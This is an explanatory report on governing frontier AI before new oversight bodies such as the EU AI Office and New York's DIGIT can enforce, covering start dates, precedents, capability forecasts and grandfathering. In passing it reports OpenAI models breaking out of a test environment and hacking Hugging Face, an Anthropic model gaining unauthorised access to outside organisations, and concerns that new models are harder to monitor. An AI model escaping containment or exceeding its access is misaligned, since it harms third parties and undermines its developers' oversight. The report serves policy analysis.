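# Governing frontier AI before a new oversight body is ready to work

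## What the gap is and which AI bodies are in it

In AI governance, the gap is the time between the decision to create an oversight body and the day that body can use its main powers in practice. These are the powers the government created the body to use, usually to demand documents from a company, test its models, order changes and penalise a refusal. The decision may be a statute, as in New York, or an administrative act, as in Brussels. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025), the European Commission decided to set up its AI Office on 24 January 2024, some months before the European Union adopted the AI Act that the office now enforces. Companies keep training and releasing models during the gap, so the government has to manage the risk through temporary powers, borrowed staff, old rules or company promises, which differ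 a good deal in what they can achieve.

The gap can mean that a new body lacks legal powers, a head, staff, money, written rules or access to the models it is supposed to examine. These rarely arrive on the same day, or even in the order one would expect. New York's AI office had an employee and a registration portal before it legally existed. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* puts its legal creation at 1 January 2027. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that the governor had presented the office's first full-time employee, a deputy director, on 21 September 2026. The office opened the portal for AI developers on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The money presumably comes last, since large developers must share the office's running costs and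 the state can hardly divide the bill before it knows who has registered.

The EU AI Office got its enforcement powers about thirty months after it was set up. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people at that point. The policy group Pour Demain judged the planned staffing too thin and recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The EU's member states, which enforce other parts of the AI Act, were further behind. By March 2026, only eight had notified the Commission of their national contact points, which were due in August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

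Giving an oversight body a budget and a head does not give it access to models. In the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies decide whether to give outside evaluators access, and they grant it under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time. Under those terms, evaluators see what the company chooses to show them.

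The gap closes only when the last necessary piece is in place, so the date in the statute is a poor guide to when it will end. A better test is whether the body has used a given power. The AI Office's power to demand information passes that test. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the letters to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. Fines and recalls are harder to carry out, and these requests are weak evidence that the office could manage either.

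### Four dates

A founding law usually has more than one start date, and news reports often confuse them. The enactment date is when a legislature adopts the law or a head of government signs it. The application date is when a legal duty starts to bind companies. The enforcement date is when an authority may start to investigate and penalise breaches of that duty. The transfer date is when powers, staff or records pass from an old authority to the new one.

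In an invented country, the president signs a Frontier AI Act on 1 March 2027. AI companies must report serious incidents from 1 September 2027. The telecoms regulator, which already has a small AI team, collects the reports until 1 January 2028, when the team and its files move to a new AI Agency. The agency gains the right to investigate and fine companies on 1 March 2028.

Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's network. If this happens in July 2027, its developer has no duty to tell anyone. In October the developer must report the break-in to the telecoms regulator, but nobody can yet fine it for failing to do so, and whether the agency may punish that failure later depends on the wording of the Act. In February 2028 the agency has the file but cannot demand the documents missing from it. If the agency cannot find anyone able to test a model until June 2028, the gap will have lasted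 fifteen months, rather than the twelve a reader of the Act would have expected.

The European case was similar. The duties on providers of general-purpose models had applied for a year before the Commission could investigate, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In the last days of that year-long gap, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan calls it the first documented case of its kind. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained afterwards that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post.

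### Frontier models and the risks that matter here

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and plan a marketing campaign, so its makers cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. Legislators need something easier to measure than capability. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on developers whose yearly revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The operation threshold only approximates capability, and it stays fixed as the most capable models improve.

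The same Act has a workable definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight; doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user, known in the field as loss of control.

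By the autumn of 2026 there had been smaller real events of each sort. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that, besides the Hugging Face breach, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Spangler adds that Anthropic had found and blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. No report suggests that any of these events came near the Act's thresholds, but they bear on when a regulator should act. The Hugging Face breach started inside a company's own test, so a regulator that looks only at products on sale would have acted too late. Recalling a product also cannot undo some harms of this kind, such as someone obtaining instructions for a weapon.

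### Where the bodies stood in December 2026

| Body | What it can do | What it cannot do, or not yet |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, restrict or recall a model, impose fines | Examine many models at once with its present staff |
| CAISSI, in the US Commerce Department | Test models that companies choose to share | Compel access, order changes or stop a release |
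| New York's office, DIGIT | Register large developers | Enforce the RAISE Act before 1 January 2027; stop a release on safety grounds, even after that date |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models that companies choose to share, publish research | Compel access, order changes or stop a release |
| Proposed US federal bodies | Nothing, since none exists | Everything in their sponsors' plans |

The AI Office has by far the strongest powers. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists them: requests for information, access to models for evaluation, corrective measures, and fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that refusing a request for information is enough to incur a fine. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports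 that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could also withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, and called the Act "fully enforced". That is true of the statute, but what it covers is less certain. The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, and Bot Mutiny notes that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers those incidents at all.

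The clearest case of a body still in the gap is New York's DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, the following spring, amendments that brought it closer to California's law on frontier models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). From January 2027, DIGIT will receive incident reports within 72 hours and regular summaries of the risks that large developers find in their internal use of models.

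The attorney general holds most of the power to punish developers. DIGIT may fine a developer $1,000 a day, after a hearing, for a missing or false registration, while the attorney general can sue large developers for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. EconoTimes reports that the attorney general announced a unit for this work only on 17 November and was still hiring for it. New York therefore has to get both DIGIT and the new unit ready by New Year.

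After that date, even a fully staffed and funded DIGIT will have no say over whether a model is safe enough to release unless the legislature expands its powers. No large developer may deploy a frontier model in the state without a current registration, but in the New York State Senate's text the registration consists of names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer that files the form and pays its share has met the condition, however dangerous its model. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a second bill would let regulators scrutinise the development of models, require independent audits and possibly limit companies' computing resources.

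CAISSI and the British institute are not strictly in a gap, because nobody has decided to give either of them the power to compel, and so neither has a date for receiving it. CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has $10 million a year and no permanent head, and that it has published no test results since the summer. The article puts the British institute's budget at about eight times as much. The British government founded its institute in 2023 as a research body, without a regulator's powers. Both are in the table because they do some of the testing that a regulator would otherwise do, and because a government in a hurry may well turn to them first.

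The gap has not begun for the U.S. federal proposals. These include a standards body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for in July, a similar White House plan, and a Senate bill for an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department.

### The gap and the slowness of law

The gap is the period between legislators' decision to create an oversight body and the point when that body can do its job. When people say that law is too slow for AI, they usually mean the time before that decision, when the work is political and consists of drafting, persuading and finding a majority. After the decision there is a mandate, normally a date, and often some money, and the open question is the administrative one of who does the job until the new body can. Officials can do little to speed up a parliament, but they can start hiring as soon as the law is signed.

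The two can overlap. A legislature can reopen its own timetable and lengthen a gap that has already opened, as the EU did for another part of the AI Act, the rules on high-risk uses of AI. Lawfare reports that the Commission proposed delaying those rules because technical standards and testing facilities might not be ready. A new body can also lose its powers soon after the gap ends. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, Spangler notes, and a successful challenge could do this to DIGIT.

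### What a designer of interim arrangements has to settle

Planning for the gap begins with a forecast of how long it will last and how much more capable models will become before it closes. Start dates depend on that forecast. A designer may want a grace period, during which a duty applies but is not enforced, or some companies do not yet have to comply. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, remembers the AI Office's supervision during its own grace period as very cooperative. A related option is grandfathering, which applies lighter or later rules to products already on the market when the law starts to apply.

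Someone must hold the new body's powers until it can use them itself. A person or agency that holds some of them in the meantime is called an interim authority. If the legal basis of the interim authority's acts is in doubt, a properly appointed official may be able to adopt them later, which is called ratification. Hiring and funding cannot wait for these arrangements, as New York's early appointment suggests.

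A savings clause keeps existing rules, permits and proceedings in force when authority moves from one body to another. In the United States, federal law can displace state law (preemption), which can remove existing rules before anyone has written new ones. Where there are no old rules to keep, voluntary agreements with companies may have to serve until new rules are in place.

The decisions about particular models are harder. In pre-release review, a government or outside body tests a model before its developer offers it to the public. Staged access means releasing the model to a small vetted group first and to wider groups later. Any review with a deadline needs a rule for what happens if the testers haven't finished in time. The rule can allow the developer to release the model (default-release) or require it to wait (default-hold). A serious incident may come before anyone has settled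 these points, so the designer also has to name in advance who will decide what to do and what that person may order.

Last, the interim period has to end, which requires a date or a test of readiness, a transfer of files and staff, and a plan in case the permanent body is never set up. An international organisation must also wait for its treaty to take effect, and states have often used a temporary body, called a preparatory commission, to ready the organisation in the meantime.

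## Estimating how long the gap will last and how far AI will move in it

A forecast of how long a gap will last can start with how many months it lasted for earlier agencies. For each of six bodies, the table gives the number of months until its main legal powers began and the number until a later date that is arguably the real end of the gap. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, became responsible for policing online platforms under the Online Safety Act.

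| Body | Founding law | Main powers begin | Months | Later milestone | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission | 1 August 1946 | 1 January 1947 | 5 | Senate confirms its chairman, 9 April 1947 | 8 |
| US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | 29 December 1970 | 28 April 1971 | 4 | First safety standards take effect, 27 August 1971 | 8 |
| PCAOB | 30 July 2002 | 25 April 2003 | 9 | US audit firms must have registered, 22 October 2003 | 15 |
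| US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | 21 July 2010 | 21 July 2011 | 12 | Senate confirms a director, 16 July 2013 | 36 |
| Ofcom, for online safety | 26 October 2023 | 17 March 2025 | 17 | Child-safety duties apply, 25 July 2025 | 21 |
| EU AI Office | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 24 | First formal requests for information, 24 August 2026 | 25 |

The median time is ten and a half months to the start of legal powers and eighteen months to the later milestone. The AI Office's row counts from the day the AI Act entered into force; counting from the Commission's decision to set up the office, in January 2024, gives thirty months.

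New oversight bodies have usually received their legal powers on time. OSHA started on the 120th day after the president signed its statute, as Congress had provided. The Securities and Exchange Commission had 270 days to declare the PCAOB fit to work and did so on the 269th. The Treasury secretary could choose the day the CFPB took over its powers and chose the last one available without a formal extension. The AI Office got its enforcement powers on schedule, on what Stan calls the Act's second anniversary. Forecasters who only want to know when legal powers will begin can therefore do fairly well by reading the statute.

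The later milestones are much harder to predict because they depend on people the legislature does not control, such as senators, job applicants and companies filling in forms. The CFPB, for example, opened on the planned day but did not have a confirmed director until two years later.

### Why OSHA took four months and the AI Office twenty-four

OSHA inherited a good deal. It was part of the Labor Department, which already enforced safety rules for government contractors, and Congress let it adopt existing industry standards without the usual rule-making procedure. The Atomic Energy Commission, the next fastest, took over the plants and workforce of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

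The EU had no earlier rules on general-purpose models for the AI Office to take over, so the office had to organise the drafting of a code of practice while it was still recruiting. But legislators also chose part of the delay by giving companies a year before the duties on general-purpose models applied, and the Commission another year before it could enforce them. The office therefore needed less than the full twenty-four months to get ready.

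Ofcom's case suggests that having rules to inherit matters more than having an organisation. Ofcom had regulated broadcasters for two decades and had more than a thousand staff when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act. It still took seventeen months, mostly because it had to draft codes of practice, consult on them and put them before Parliament. The CFPB fits this explanation badly, as at least one of the six cases was likely to. It inherited both rules and staff from older agencies but still took a year, longer than the PCAOB, which Congress created from scratch.

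A new AI regulator will probably resemble Ofcom or the AI Office more than OSHA, because there are no long-settled standards for testing frontier models that it could adopt on its first day and few experienced inspectors to transfer. Seventeen to twenty-four months seems a reasonable first guess for a body that must write its own safety rules. A body with a narrower job can start sooner. New York has allowed just over twelve months for DIGIT, which will mainly register developers and receive their reports.

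### Precedents that never finished

All six bodies in the table eventually got their powers. Any search for precedents among existing agencies will find this, because failed attempts left no agency behind. The gap is still open for the organisation meant to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and has not taken effect. Adding this case to the six raises the median gap from ten and a half months to twelve. The average can no longer be calculated, because the length of this gap is unknown and may be infinite, which is a good reason to use the median.

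The choice of cases can also determine the estimate. An advocate of a quick start will cite OSHA and the Atomic Energy Commission, and a company that wants more time will cite the EU. Four of the six bodies are American, and Congress created two of them, the PCAOB and the CFPB, under unusual pressure to act after financial scandals. A careful forecaster would write down the criteria for a relevant precedent before looking up any dates, and would include bodies that have not yet started work.

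Six cases are too few for a narrow forecast. If the next gap were drawn at random from the same pool, it would have a one in seven chance of being longer than all six, and the same chance of being shorter than all six. A new AI regulator is hardly a random draw, so the uncertainty is larger than these odds suggest.

### What models learned to do in eight months

The danger from frontier models can change much more in a few months than the danger from a factory, which OSHA's officials could assume would be about the same in August as it had been in April. Scores on a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly the models' abilities can change. The benchmark consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, people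 could solve every game and frontier models scored below 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On 17 November, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 percent.

Some of that rise comes from a change in how the testers ran the games. ARC Prize's standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model keeps only the notes it writes down between moves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories, so the model doesn't have to work out the game again at each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes alone raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in a setup that raises its models' scores, but its argument for this one is reasonable, since its customers get the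 same settings.

The fairer comparison uses the standard setup throughout. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on it, according to ARC Prize (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Scores still rose from under 1 percent to 70 percent in eight months, and most of the rise came late. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by early September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on the adapted one. A regulator that checked progress every six months could easily have missed the whole rise.

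The change was also uneven. On ARC Prize's list, the newest large models from Google and Anthropic scored above 97 percent by mid-November, while several smaller or cheaper models released that autumn scored below 6 percent. Test setup may explain some of the difference. Even so, scores rose fastest among the models that an AI oversight body is meant to supervise.

Games are a long way from catastrophic risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests something closer to it by having models attack simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. This is a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in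 three of ten attempts.

By December AISI had built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship as recently as July, never solved it. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to stay unsolved "for a lot longer".

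The conditions favoured the attacker, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same performance. For a regulator, the result without safeguards is still more important than one with them, because it shows what someone who stole the model or defeated its safeguards could do. The two ranges are too different to give a rate of progress, but they show that a test the best models could not complete in April had become too easy before the end of the year.

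### Sixteen times in one year, 256 times in two

To forecast from such changes, a planner needs a measure that grows at a roughly steady rate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) offers one for AI research itself. Its eight research tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries them out. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

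The main score is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a result and the model needs 20, its multiplier is two. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, scored 2.3. Among frontier models, the multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025.

The number of doublings in a gap is its length divided by the doubling time, and the efficiency gain is two raised to that number. With a doubling time of three months, a twelve-month gap has four doublings, so the models at its end would be 2⁴ = 16 times as efficient as those at its start. After a twenty-four-month gap, with eight doublings, they would be 2⁸ = 256 times as efficient. OSHA's four-month gap would have only one and a third doublings, a gain of about two and a half times.

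Doubling the length of the gap therefore squares the growth factor over that period. This is the strongest argument for keeping gaps short, and a reason to check the doubling time carefully, because a small error in it compounds in the same way. The next table applies this calculation to other figures from the same benchmark and to AISI's estimates of the length of cyber task a model can complete on its own.

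| What is growing | Doubling time in months | Growth in a 12-month gap | Growth in a 24-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier since December 2025, central estimate | 3.0 | 16 times | 256 times |
| The same, fast end of the 95 percent interval | 1.7 | 133 times | about 18,000 times |
| The same, slow end of the interval | 5.0 | 5 times | 28 times |
| Compute multiplier before December 2025 | 14.0 | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
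| Quality of the final research result, 2023 to 2026 | 14.6 | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
| Length of cyber tasks, AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 8 | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Length of cyber tasks, AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 | 6 times | 34 times |

### Why the extrapolation can mislead

The largest and smallest figures in the last column both come from Jaffe and Sherburn's data. Within the recent trend alone, statistical uncertainty allows anything from 28-fold to 18,000-fold growth over two years. The row on final results is a stronger reason for caution about the figure of 256. It covers the same models and tasks but compares the quality of their final results instead of the computing time they used. By that measure, progress has not sped up, and a two-year gap would bring roughly a threefold improvement. Models have become much faster at reaching an expert's result without going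 far beyond it.

The factor of 256 also gives an odd result if taken literally. A model 256 times as efficient as Opus 5.5 would match 40 hours of an expert's computing time in about four minutes. Many of the tasks involve training a model, and four minutes is probably too short for one useful experiment. Either the trend has to slow before then, or the benchmark has to measure efficiency differently.

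Past trends have accelerated. An official planning in August 2024 for the AI Office's two-year gap, using the doubling time at that point of fourteen months, would have forecast a little over threefold growth. Applying the slow rate up to December 2025 and the fast one from then until August 2026 gives roughly thirteenfold growth, four times the official's forecast, even without counting any jump when the trend changed. Assuming today's rate for the whole period would have produced a forecast nineteen times too high.

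AISI made a similar revision in only three months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 in February 2026, and that the next two models it covered, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat even the faster trend. AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction. Its test suite was also running short of hard tasks. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, only six would take eight hours or more, and the new models completed nearly all of those. Such a test can no longer register improvement, so a planner who relied on it would see progress appear to slow when it might be speeding up. ARC-AGI-3 on the adapted setup can no longer register improvement either.

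The benchmark may also not resemble the work that matters. TasteVal's tasks run on a single processor and give quick, clean scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found no truly new ideas. Real research may need new ideas more often, and if so, the measured trend would overstate AI's progress in it. Other biases make the benchmark understate what AI can do. For example, Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the human experts, so a laboratory willing to spend the same amount could presumably get more out of it.

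The growth figures do not measure danger. A model that needs a sixteenth of the computing time for its experiments is not sixteen times as likely to help someone build a weapon, but it raises risk indirectly because faster research brings the next dangerous capability sooner. A designer planning interim arrangements would do better to take a slow and a fast case from the table, check whether the arrangements would still work in both, and repeat the estimate every few months. If they would work only in the slow case, relying on them for a two-year gap means risking that the slower measure is wrong.

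### Nine OpenAI flagships in one gap

Counting releases avoids most of these problems because it needs no benchmark or curve. In the table, the AI Office's gap runs from 1 August 2024 to 2 August 2026. During that time, OpenAI released at least nine models that it presented as its best or largest at the time: o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 by April 2025; GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 between August and December 2025; and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the first seven months of 2026. This count leaves out previews, small versions and models made mainly for coding. One could reasonably add GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which would make eleven.

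Six of the nine flagships came in the second year, when the duties applied but could not yet be enforced. An office that wanted to examine all of this developer's models before release would have had about eight weeks for each, while Anthropic, Google and others were also releasing theirs. GPT-6 Astra followed about a month after the enforcement powers began.

A list of releases still misses some of the progress. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version of the same model. The newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and was the first model to complete the Cooling Tower range, which the earlier version had failed. A regulator whose duties begin only when a company announces a new model would have had no duty to examine the newer version.

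## Setting start dates and treating models already on the market

A founding law has to set the date when duties begin and specify whether they cover models already in use. OpenAI released six flagship models in the second year of the AI Office's gap, so moving a start date by six months could change how the law treats about three models from that company alone.

A drafter can start every duty on the same date or phase them in. A single date is easier to explain, but it has to be late enough for the duty that takes longest to prepare for, such as running a test that has no standard yet. With phases, incident reporting can start within weeks and testing can start later.

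Enforcement can begin when the duties take effect or later. If both start together, the authority must be ready on the first day. A grace period gives it more time to prepare, but some breaches during that period may never be punished. If a required document is still missing when enforcement begins, the authority can act on the continuing failure. It is harder to punish a company for a report that arrived two months late but before enforcement began, unless the law expressly allows it.

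Full grandfathering exempts products already on sale for as long as they stay essentially the same. Partial grandfathering gives them a later deadline or waives some of the duties. A drafter can also refuse any exemption, so that old products must comply on the first day or leave the market. Both forms of grandfathering give companies a reason to release products just before the cut-off.

### The AI Act's calendar for general-purpose models

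Article 113 of the AI Act, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, sets 2 August 2026 as the general start date, with exceptions. Chapter V, which contains the duties on providers of general-purpose models, applied a year earlier, from 2 August 2025. The drafters expressly excluded Article 101, which lets the Commission fine those providers, from the early start. They gave the chapter on investigative powers no early date, so the general date applied to it. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* notes that many reports wrongly said those powers started in August 2025.

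All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address systemic risks, which include loss of control, cyberattacks and help with weapons.

Article 111 deals with products that were on the market before the rules applied. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* treats them in five ways:

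| Already on the EU market | Cut-off date | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate images, sound, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Must mark their output by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | The same | Must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
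| Parts of certain large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by the end of 2030 |

General-purpose models are partly grandfathered, since they must comply by a deadline whether or not the developer changes them. High-risk systems, which include AI for sorting job applicants or assessing credit, are almost fully grandfathered. A recruitment system sold to private employers before the cut-off may never have to comply if its maker doesn't change the design.

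The cut-off dates depend on when a provider places a product on the market, so they have little bearing on models that a company is still testing internally. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the Act generally exempts testing before release, which left the Hugging Face breach in a legal grey area.

### Three models, two months and a year apart

Suppose one developer releases three models in the EU, called Alder, Birch and Cedar, all advanced enough to be subject to the heaviest duties.

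Alder reached customers on 15 July 2025, eighteen days before the duties began, so its developer has until 2 August 2027 to write the documentation, publish the training summary and assess the systemic risks. If a researcher discovers in October 2026 that the developer has done none of this, the Commission can ask about it but can hardly impose a fine, because the deadline is still ten months away.

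Birch went on sale next, on 15 September 2025. The duties applied from that day, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, ten and a half months later. If Birch still had no training summary by then, the Commission could act.

Cedar came out on 15 September 2026, when both the duties and the enforcement powers were in place. Its developer had one obligation even before the release. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a provider has to tell the Commission if it knows that a model in development will belong to the most advanced class.

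| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released in the EU | 15 July 2025 | 15 September 2025 | 15 September 2026 |
| Must comply from | 2 August 2027 | Release | Release, with notification earlier |
| Commission can enforce from | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 | Release |
| Months on sale before enforcement | 24½ | 10½ | 0 |

By releasing Alder two months earlier than Birch, the developer gained a full extra year before anyone could enforce the duties.

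Deciding which deadline applies is harder when the developer improves Alder. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines count a model's life from its main pre-training run, the long first stage of training, and treat the developer's own later work on it as part of the same model. On that reading, Alder would keep the 2027 deadline even if the developer did much more fine-tuning in 2026, but a model from a new pre-training run would not. This is uncomfortable because a newer version of the same model can be much better at cyberattacks, as AISI found with Claude Mythos Preview.

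In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) proposed a risk-based test for when a change to a high-risk system counts as a substantial modification. Under their test, ordinary fine-tuning would not count, but removing safety layers or otherwise clearly raising the risk would. They also suggested borrowing a practice from medical regulation, in which a developer describes planned changes in advance and the regulator approves them during its first review. They acknowledge that such a plan cannot cover unforeseen changes. That is a serious limit for frontier models, whose developers often learn what a new version can do only by testing it. A risk-based test could still help with Alder, because a large gain in dangerous abilities would end the exemption even if the developer kept the name and the original pre-training run.

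### What the AI Office did before it could enforce

In the year from August 2025, the AI Office relied on the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and a good deal of discussion. The Code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, describe how providers can meet their duties under the Act. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* reports that more than 25 companies signed it, in return for less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance another way. Lawfare lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the rules stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*.

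EUbusiness reported that, under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the office would work closely with providers in the first year, particularly those that followed the Code. It did this through what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which providers gave the office information and discussed with it how they could better assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission still prefers to check compliance through these talks, and it planned to intensify them after August 2026. It reserves its formal powers for cases in which the talks are not enough.

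Most accounts of how well this worked come from the Commission or from lawyers for the companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), one of the few outside checks, is less favorable. Every developer covered by the duties had to publish a training summary, but a year after that duty began, Euractiv reported that many had provided only sketchy information or none. Some of the missing summaries may be for models released before August 2025, and those summaries are not due until 2027. But the Commission also had to write to developers that had ignored its informal questions about copyright.

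Publishing a form is among the Act's less demanding duties and among the easiest for outsiders to check. Compliance with the more demanding duties, which outsiders can't see, may have been worse, or it may have been better because a developer has its own reasons to find out whether its model could help someone make a weapon. Because of the grace period, the office had few ways to find out other than asking developers.

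In November 2025, the office opened a confidential whistleblower channel through which people who work with providers can report possible violations. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who support enforcement, came later. The European Commission reports that the panel had only recently held its first meeting when the enforcement powers began.

### The first requests for information

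The office's first formal letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler considered them more complicated than the title suggested. They probably date from 24 August 2026. Mills gives a later date, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the letters had gone to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

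The questions varied by company. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the office had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Some providers received no safety questions because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months, so cooperating during the grace period seems to have helped them.

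If a company refuses to answer a request, the Commission has to send another and can fine the company only if it leaves that one unanswered too, according to Euractiv. Enforcement therefore started with letters, which a company could put off answering for a while longer even though the grace period was over.

In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it asked how many safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further, with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most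 demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Sending more questions will not solve that problem unless the office can check the answers.

### Late governments and the Digital Omnibus

Most EU member states missed the deadline for designating national authorities under the AI Act. By 2 August 2025, each state had to designate at least one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify AI products, and one market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A week before the deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most states behind schedule. By 17 June 2026, nine states had both authorities in place, twelve had them partly in place and six had designated none, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act.

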